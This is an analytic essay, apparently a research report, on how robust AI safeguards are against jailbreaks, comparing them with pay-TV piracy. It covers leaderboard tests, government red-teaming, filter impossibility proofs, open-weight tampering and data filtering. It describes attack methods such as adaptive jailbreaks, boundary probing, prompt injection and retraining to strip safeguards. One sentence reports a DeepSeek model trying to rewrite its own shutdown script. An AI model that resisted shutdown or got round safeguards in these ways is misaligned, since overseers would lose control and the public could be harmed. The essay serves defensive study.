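The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Automated graders judged the answers. When people checked 600 of them, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

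Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, even though the expert had not tailored them to Grok.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak to price. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. An attacker should therefore expect to need at least 333 attempts, whereas about one in 16 attempts on Grok 4.5 succeeded. By this simple calculation, the two strongest models were at least 21 times harder to break than Grok. The dollar estimates differ by a factor of about 240, so much of that difference must come from other parts of FAR.AI's estimate, such as the cost of each attempt.

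The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for ranking the models but don't show what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, but they cite recent research in which some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and this effect disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

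The leaderboard is only weak evidence on whether each round is getting harder. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in the test, but neither did Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether the newer models improved. SpaceXAI's two models can be compared because both failed. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

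### The minimum standard

FAR.AI also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Companies can meet it with defences that other developers have described publicly and already use.

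A model that fails is therefore easier to break than it needs to be. Passing is much weaker evidence, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It plans to update the attacks, which is necessary to keep the standard useful because companies can train their safeguards against a fixed list.

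FAR.AI's main argument for a common floor is that attackers can switch models. Someone Claude refuses can try Grok, so one company's investment protects the public less if a comparable model can be broken with $58 worth of effort. The argument is strongest for help that several models can give, because breaking a weaker model won't help with a task that only the best-defended one can do.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

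FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that AISI had broken its safeguards in every round. Both results can be right, because the two teams ran very different tests.

FAR.AI used fixed attacks, in which testers wrote every message in advance, including follow-ups, and changed nothing in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are too expensive to run across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed ones tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about its two top-ranked models.

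AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and had inside information from OpenAI. They also tried long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, whereas FAR.AI scored answers in a chat. Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported, so it may already have fixed some weaknesses.

No published test distinguishes between these explanations. As with Sol, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and FAR.AI did not, which makes it less likely that the repairs to Sol are the whole explanation. The two tests show that GPT-5.6 Sol resists low-effort, ready-made attacks and that a skilled team with inside help can still bypass its safeguards. Most real attackers fall between those two cases, and neither test measured how far they would get.

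In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. AISI's record fits this for the best-defended systems. A publicly known weakness was enough to bypass the safeguards on the first model in its comparison, but the second required a new jailbreak. Techniques from public forums were still enough on Grok 4.5.

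### The next round at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company retested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so it should notice if an old attack starts working again.

The improvement was not steady. OpenAI scores how safely its models respond to biology requests without an outside classifier. On the most severe requests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.958 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower, at 0.943, although Sol had stronger classifiers around it. Astra scored 0.998, which cut the shortfall from a perfect score from Sol's 0.057 to 0.002. Astra also refused more harmless biology requests, about 2.2% of the test set compared with 1.1% for Sol.

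OpenAI ran these tests itself, and refusals are only one of its safety layers. But the results suggest that OpenAI made its model considerably harder to misuse in the two months between the releases.

A successful jailbreak of Astra would also be worth more to attackers. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In an outside test, it solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Attackers have more reason to spend weeks on a jailbreak when the model is this capable, so risk can rise even while jailbreaks get harder to find.

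### A mathematical limit on filters

Safeguards might keep improving until jailbreaks are too expensive for almost anyone, but one common design has a limit that engineering can't remove. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, studied filters that check a prompt before it reaches the model. Their team included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They proved that such a filter can't be guaranteed to work if four conditions hold:

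- The filter uses much less computing power than the model.
- It sits outside the model and can't see the model's weights or internal calculations.
- Users send a wide variety of harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers have proposed ways to build them since 1996, and the proof also relies on other standard tools of cryptography.

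Under these conditions, there are models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. For any filter F of this kind,

Pr(F blocks one of these harmful prompts) ≈ Pr(F blocks a harmless prompt),

where the difference is too small to be of any use. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts will therefore stop only about 1% of these harmful ones. If the filter works by giving each prompt a danger score, both kinds get the same spread of scores, and moving the threshold doesn't help.

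A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. It applies even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where harm is very hard to judge from the answer itself. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They accept that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is less worrying for an answer that openly lists the steps for making a weapon.

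### What the proof leaves open

Ball and colleagues proved the first theorem, that vulnerable models exist, by designing one. The theorem does not show that Claude or GPT is such a model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes further than the proof by extending the result to every filter-based system. The proof rules out an outside filter that takes little compute and is guaranteed to protect every model.

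Some evidence suggests the problem is practical too. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two small, freely available filters. One filter missed 34% of them and the other missed 79%. When they disguised the prompts, the better filter missed between 66% and 88%. Quanta Magazine also reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues at Berkeley used a simpler method inspired by the theory to get forbidden information from DeepSeek, Grok and Google's Gemini. These experiments show that weak filters fail against a stronger model, but they provide little evidence about companies that combine several stronger layers.

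The most obvious way around the theorem is to have the safeguard read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's newer classifiers and those on GPT-5.6 Sol do. It matters that this check comes first. If the low-compute first screen were a filter outside the model, the theorem would apply to it, and a prompt that got past it would never reach the stronger check.

A safeguard that the theorem doesn't cover can still be broken, as AISI showed with GPT-5.6 Sol. But nobody has proved that every defence of this kind must fail. Ball and colleagues conclude that a government auditing a model's safety should have access to its weights, because testing it from outside may not be enough.

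A company could also give its filter as much computing power as the model, but checking every prompt this way would be slow and expensive. Account monitoring costs less, and it can take longer to analyze a conversation than a filter can because the user isn't waiting for the result.

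## Open-weight models, where the user holds the whole system

Account monitoring and hosted classifiers can't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can run it in private without filters, and further training can undo its refusal training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

The developer can't take the model back either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. Sky could post new cards to its subscribers, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on the day of the government's order. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The developer can also try to trace altered copies, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

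On 16 June 2026, four days after the order that took Fable 5 offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The US testing centre CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as similar to GPT-5.2 (released December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. It describes the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". In April, CAISI had tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

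These gaps limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. If open-weight models catch up within four to eight months, the UK AI Security Institute's "adaptation buffer" lasts roughly that long.

### Safeguards added after training

A smart card's chip made its secrets hard to read. Downloaded weights have no such physical protection, so any resistance to tampering has to come from how the developer trained the model. Researchers measure this resistance by how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard, counted in tokens of text or in training steps. Each step adjusts the weights after processing one batch of text.

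Many researchers have tried to make a finished model forget a dangerous subject, a process called unlearning. Their defences have mostly failed when other people tested them. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred. It introduces a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models.

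Users can also damage these safeguards without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning people weakened a model's safety training while adapting the model to their own work.

### Deep Ignorance

Unlearning probably fails so often because it hides knowledge that is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop the model from ever learning the dangerous material. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on an ordinary collection of text and others on the same collection without documents related to biological threats.

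The filter has two stages. A program first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which is about 92% of the collection. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, can then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For most of the training, the team applied a stricter filter by skipping the second stage and removing every document the first had flagged.

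O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss of the filtered models' ability in other subjects.

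The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after their original training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

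### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, could prevent this. But no combination of defences held when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the facts.

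If the facts are easy to find, a person may not need the model, so this weakness matters less. It matters more if they can't understand what they find.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering will probably be less useful for cybersecurity, where the dangerous skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

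The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the invented documents taught the models enough about the subject's style to guess better.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run costs about $50 in rented computing (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

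That price applies only if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect text to be harder to get than computing, because the harmless dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. They did not release the documents their filter removed. The protection may therefore depend more on keeping dangerous text scarce than on the price of computing, and nobody has measured how scarce that text is.

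Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on specialised models that predict protein properties, which developers usually release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect grew with model size. Retraining on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance, for at most about $80. They concluded that filtering was moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the data.

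### Making a model slower to relearn

Later studies have looked for ways to raise that cost. They mostly use a harmless subject such as medicine in place of weapons, because small research models contain too little information about weapons for an effect to show.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They measured the effect as

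slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary,

where C_filtered is the computing used to train the filtered model and C_ordinary is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000, compared with about 30 when they removed whole documents.

They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it has never seen. After the same refusal training, the model with words removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one. The model with whole documents removed did worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

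Any filter makes mistakes. The *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Shilov and colleagues instead trained a model so that its knowledge of biology collected in a small, separate group of parameters, which they then set to zero. This method handled wrongly labelled documents better than filtering did and preserved more of the model's other knowledge, though training took about 6% more computing. Undoing it took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for strict filtering, compared with 13 million for unlearning.

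*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. A developer could then publish a model without its most dangerous modules and offer the full version only to approved users. Anthropic distinguishes Fable from Mythos in a similar way, but with safeguards that it can enforce only on a hosted model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) achieved the largest gain in resistance. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in one step after every 50 steps of ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

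| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, relearning took about 20 times as much text with suppression as with document filtering alone, and suppression barely reduced general ability. If the advantage keeps growing with size, it could become substantial in the models that companies release. But Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and their largest is tiny by commercial standards.

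The 2.09 million tokens are also only 0.01% of that model's original training data. Filtering individual words, which produced the 7,000-fold slowdown in Rathi and Radford's study, took only about twice as much text to undo as filtering documents. The slowdown measures how little a model has learned, but it is a poor guide to how hard the model is to teach.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

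Someone may remove every safeguard, so a developer needs to know before release how dangerous the model would be without them. A model that refuses every harmful request in testing may still be very capable once it stops refusing.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods to produce versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They kept these versions private.

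In biology, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one internal test, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them.

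OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also evaluates whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and the company released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, since a real attacker could have better data or tools. They could only test it with the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when those methods improve.

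They also found that partial filtering may have no effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full amount.

### Release rules in 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats malicious retraining as a necessary test before an open release, because ordinary tests show only the minimum a model can do. The results still depend on how testers measure harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, attacks by experts, and trials of how much a model helps real people. Automated tests are broad and repeatable but capture little of the back-and-forth between a person and a model.

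On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a summary of its release policy. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will approve hosted and open-weight releases separately and rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
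|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | The same committee's approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

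For every model intended for open release, DeepSeek will also run tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. In November, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them.

Zhao (2026), in the *Beijing News*, explains that DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is willing to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model's unwillingness to do harm is weak reassurance when its weights are open, because a user can retrain it to comply. Reports of DeepSeek's policy describe testing with outside filters removed. They do not mention retraining the model to cause harm before testing it, which OpenAI did. If DeepSeek doesn't do this, its test is easier to pass than OpenAI's.

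The tiers are also relative, so DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a rival publishes a stronger model. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its safety analyses for L3 models. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need.

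### The case for releasing weights

Much of what researchers know about these safeguards comes from open-weight models. *TamperBench* depends on them, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering changes a network internally. A researcher with access only to a hosted model can't examine its weights and may lose access if the provider objects.

Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or security team can run the model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, and can avoid the false positives that Katie Moussouris complained about in Fable 5. The release can't be undone, which is dangerous if the model turns out to be harmful but also protects users from losing a tool overnight, as Fable 5's users did.

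The strongest argument for many releases is that people can already download an equally capable model, so withholding another would hardly inconvenience an attacker. This argument holds only if the existing model is just as free of safeguards. An equally capable hosted model is not a fair comparison, because an attacker has to get past its classifiers and avoid the provider's monitoring.

Even a fair comparison can mislead when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose each new release is only 5% more capable than the best open-weight model before it. After ten releases, the best model is 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times as capable as the original, although no single release added much. Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem in their own method and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase. In their tests, gpt-oss was worse than o3 at cybersecurity. Ten months later,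 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered about as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.6.

*Beyond the Binary* reports no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety, since the models keep getting more capable. It recommends stricter assurances for the most powerful releases instead of one rule for all. The ten most downloaded open-weight models already differ greatly in capability, and a rule strict enough for the most capable would also burden many models that pose little risk.

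## What the pay-TV and AI cases share, and where the comparison fails

A pirate could take a smart card home and experiment on it, and anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, but a hosted model stays on its provider's computers. The table compares all three with the older VideoCipher II boxes, using the costs and repair times from the cases above.

| | VideoCipher II boxes | Sky and DirecTV smart cards | Hosted models such as Claude Fable 5 | Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 |
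|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker holds | The complete descrambler | A working card and box | An account | The complete model |
| What is secret | Keys inside the box | Keys, and often the algorithm, inside the card | The weights, and the classifiers' parameters and thresholds | Almost nothing |
| Whether the operator can see attacks | No | No | Yes, though it may not recognise them | No |
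| Time and cost of a fix | Years, and about $200 a subscriber | Hours to weeks for a countermeasure; months, and roughly $5 to $15 a subscriber, for a card swap | Hours to days for a known jailbreak; weeks or months for a deeper flaw | No fix reaches copies that people already have |
| How a break spreads | Dealers sell altered boxes | Dealers sell cards; hobbyists share programs and control words | People copy a prompt | People copy altered weights |
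| How long its fruits last | Until the channel leaves the old signal | Until the next countermeasure or card swap | The jailbreak works until the repair, but an answer can stay useful for years | Indefinitely |
| Cost to honest users | Installing a new box | Installing a new card | Blocked or weaker answers to harmless requests | Little, unless the developer removed knowledge they need |

The hosted model differs from the others in most rows of the table. An open-weight model has more in common with a 1980s descrambler than with a hosted model of the same ability. How far the pay-TV precedent applies to an AI model therefore depends heavily on where the model runs.

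### Attackers choose the weakest part

Pirates broke VideoCipher II by replacing the chip that checked whether the customer had paid, without attacking the system's DES encryption. Card pirates likewise targeted keys and control words instead of the cipher. A subscriber who restreams the unscrambled picture doesn't have to break anything.

People who want harmful help from AI can look for a subject with weak safeguards as well as a weak part of the system. Davies reports that it took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model".

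That slogan fits television better than AI. Every method of breaking into a pay-TV system gave the viewer the same film, but a weaker AI model gives its user less help than a stronger one.

Bypasses spread in both fields. Pirates copied the program from Sky's 07 card across Europe, and anyone who found the right website could get the Canal+ code. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, and the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks. A prompt is easier to distribute than a pirate card because nobody has to manufacture or mail it.

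Wide circulation also helps the defender. Pay-TV operators bought pirate cards and looked for ways to make them fail, as *Copyright and DRM* describes, and an AI company can read the jailbreaks that people post on X. The company has much more trouble with a jailbreak that people use but keep private.

### The arms-race argument

The best case for expecting AI safeguards to fail as pay-TV scrambling did draws on computer security more broadly. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers and AI developers are in a cat-and-mouse game, which the attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences. Its examples come from software and internet routing, but most of its reasoning would also apply to pay-TV smart cards.

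Williams-King and colleagues point out that an attacker can send a model any text, and that the model has no strict boundary between the company's standing instructions and the user's message. They compare this to memory errors, software flaws that can let an attacker's data take control of a program. Programmers have been patching these flaws for decades, yet they still account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. The lasting remedies are to write programs in a language that rules out such errors or to prove mathematically that the code is correct.

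The second step is that attacks take less effort than defences, since anyone can write a new prompt but a new defence takes research and training. In 2024, even bloggers could keep up-to-date lists of working jailbreaks. One well-known sentence could override the system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

Finally, developers mostly add safety after a model has learned everything else, and they block attack techniques one at a time, so similar techniques may still work. Image-recognition researchers have faced the same problem. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of some 9,000 papers on images designed to fool recognition software, none of which produced a satisfactory long-term defence.

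In 1993, Sky repeatedly disabled clone cards by exploiting small differences between them and genuine cards, and pirates corrected the differences each time. The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar in 2026. It had reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, and although OpenAI worked to block them, the institute expected to find more like them.

The claim about cost holds up less well now, because it rests largely on evidence from 2024 and the best safeguards have since become much harder to break. FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding a universal jailbreak, although it could break Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58.

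Williams-King and colleagues allow for this possibility. They argue that a defender cannot stay ahead while new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences, so the defender has to invest heavily at the start to change that balance. Sky did this with the custom chip in its 10 card, which only a few laboratories could reverse engineer. The arms-race argument is therefore convincing for safeguards that a company adds cheaply and patches after complaints, but it gives less reason to expect that ordinary attackers will be able to afford to break every expensive safeguard.

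### Patching a whole family of attacks

A company might also stop more attacks if each repair covered more than the technique that prompted it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each kind and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests. They then used the imitations to train a classifier that checks users' requests.

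The retrained classifier reduced the success rate of the original six kinds of attack by 99.6%, and that of variants it had never seen by 93.6%. Across both groups, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and 1.3% with them. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

This repair is much broader than Sky's early countermeasures, which pirates could undo by correcting a bug. But the result also supports the claim that patches leave some similar attacks working. Unseen variants kept 6.4% of their original success rate, sixteen times the 0.4% that known attacks kept. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the repaired system first. They acknowledge that someone who knows how the method works may be able to design attacks around it.

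Some attacks on computer systems have largely gone away. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare because programmers can tell a database exactly which text is a command and which is only data.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent remedy for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document or email that a model will read. A language model only predicts the next token, and nothing in its design separates instructions from data. Blocking known phrases achieves little because an attacker can always reword them.

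David C recommends limiting the damage instead. A model that reads emails from strangers, for example, should not have access to powerful tools. This is good advice for prompt injection but less useful for many jailbreaks, where the answer itself is dangerous.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute see a more hopeful precedent in ordinary software, which became more secure partly because outsiders reported its flaws, and think bounties could do the same for AI safeguards. Pay-TV companies got some of this benefit by hiring former pirates, though usually after they had done their damage.

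### What the provider can see

DirecTV's receivers could not report a hacked card, so the company never knew how many there were. *Copyright and DRM* describes a cable station that did find pirates' customers, by advertising a free T-shirt with a telephone number that legitimate viewers could not see.

The provider of a hosted model doesn't need such tricks, because every request reaches its own computers from an account it can close. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring among the company's protections, along with safeguards that block requests. Monitoring works partly because attackers seldom succeed on the first try. David C notes that they will probably have to refine an attack, so their failed attempts can give them away.

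*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, shows that an automated attack can probe the boundary a classifier has learned. The probing sets off many flags, so the paper recommends monitoring requests in batches as well as one at a time.

### Illustration: closing an account early

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

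1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is only about 2%. A pay-TV pirate could always keep trying, because the operator could not see how many times someone had experimented on a card at home.

The example leaves out new accounts. Someone who opens 50 accounts and makes 20 attempts on each is back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

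It also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, although attackers learn from their failures. They can do some of that learning on models that no provider monitors. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on leading systems. An attacker who has practised this way may need only a few attempts on the hosted model.

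The value of p may be too low as well. The security company Gray Swan takes attacks from public jailbreaking competitions and measures how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed success rates for getting help with chemical weapons of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 25% for Astra and 69% for Gemini. Most users could not devise attacks as good as those that win competitions, but they can copy them once they are public.

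Finally, the provider has to know which accounts to close. When Fable 5 was new, its classifiers flagged nearly every question about biology, so a rule that closed an account after 20 flags would have shut out a working biologist within a day or so. The formula assumes that providers can already tell a persistent attacker from an honest user with an unusual job.

### Illustration: the share of time exposed

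A provider can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. Over many rounds of breaks and repairs, the share of time that a system is open to attack is

fix time / (holding time + fix time),

where the holding time is how long each version lasts before someone breaks it.

Suppose pirates break a smart card after 12 months and the operator takes another six months to replace it. The system is exposed for 6/(12 + 6), or 33%, of the time. Now suppose a hosted model's safeguards last 60 days before someone breaks them, and the provider repairs them in two days. That system is exposed for 2/(60 + 2), or about 3%, of the time. The AI safeguards break roughly nine times as often as the card, but they leave the system exposed for about a tenth as much of the time.

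These figures are invented, and a real card could do worse. Sky's 09 card went into full use in May 1994, and pirates had broken it completely by about October. Sky replaced it at the end of October 1995, so the card was broken for about 12½ of its 17½ months in use, or 71%. That percentage overstates how much pirates could watch, because Sky kept disabling pirate cards.

The provider's advantage depends on finding out about a break quickly. If a jailbreak stays secret for 30 days before the two-day repair begins, the exposure becomes 32/(60 + 32), or 35%, slightly worse than the smart card in the example. Pay-TV operators usually heard about a break because pirates had to advertise to make money, but a person using a jailbreak for a private purpose has good reason to keep it secret.

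Anthropic's own 2025 forecast was also less optimistic than 3%, with a highly effective universal jailbreak public on at most 10 to 20% of days. If each repair took two days, a new public jailbreak every 10 to 20 days would be enough to reach that limit.

The formula also counts all exposed days equally, although a day of free television costs the operator very little and a day may be enough for an attacker to get a dangerous answer from a model. It leaves out repairs that make a service worse for honest users, as the new classifier on Fable 5 did for programmers.

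### A safety layer has no key to change

When a pay-TV operator changes a key, copies of the old key stop working immediately. The system's design stays the same, and honest subscribers notice nothing. Operators had trouble only when the key was too short, as with Discret 11, or when a pirate could extract the new key from a card.

Safety layers have no equivalent secret to change. Refusal training and classifiers both use examples to learn a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. A jailbreak gets a harmful request onto the wrong side of that boundary, so the attacker doesn't need to know a secret.

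*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine-learning defences. It allows a defence to keep a small amount of information secret, but normally only if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system. A defence that added the same secret numbers to every output would fail the second condition, because an attacker who knew an output's original value could subtract it to find the numbers.

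A classifier's parameters only partly meet the first condition. Anthropic could retrain a classifier in well under an hour, but a new version trained on mostly the same examples will probably draw much the same boundary, so many of the old mistakes may survive. A new control word, by contrast, is unrelated to the previous one. The parameters don't meet the second condition at all, because each refusal shows the user which side of the boundary a request fell on.

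*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed protecting classifiers with a secret key. The defence assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm and the training data and can see the classifier's output, but does not have the key.

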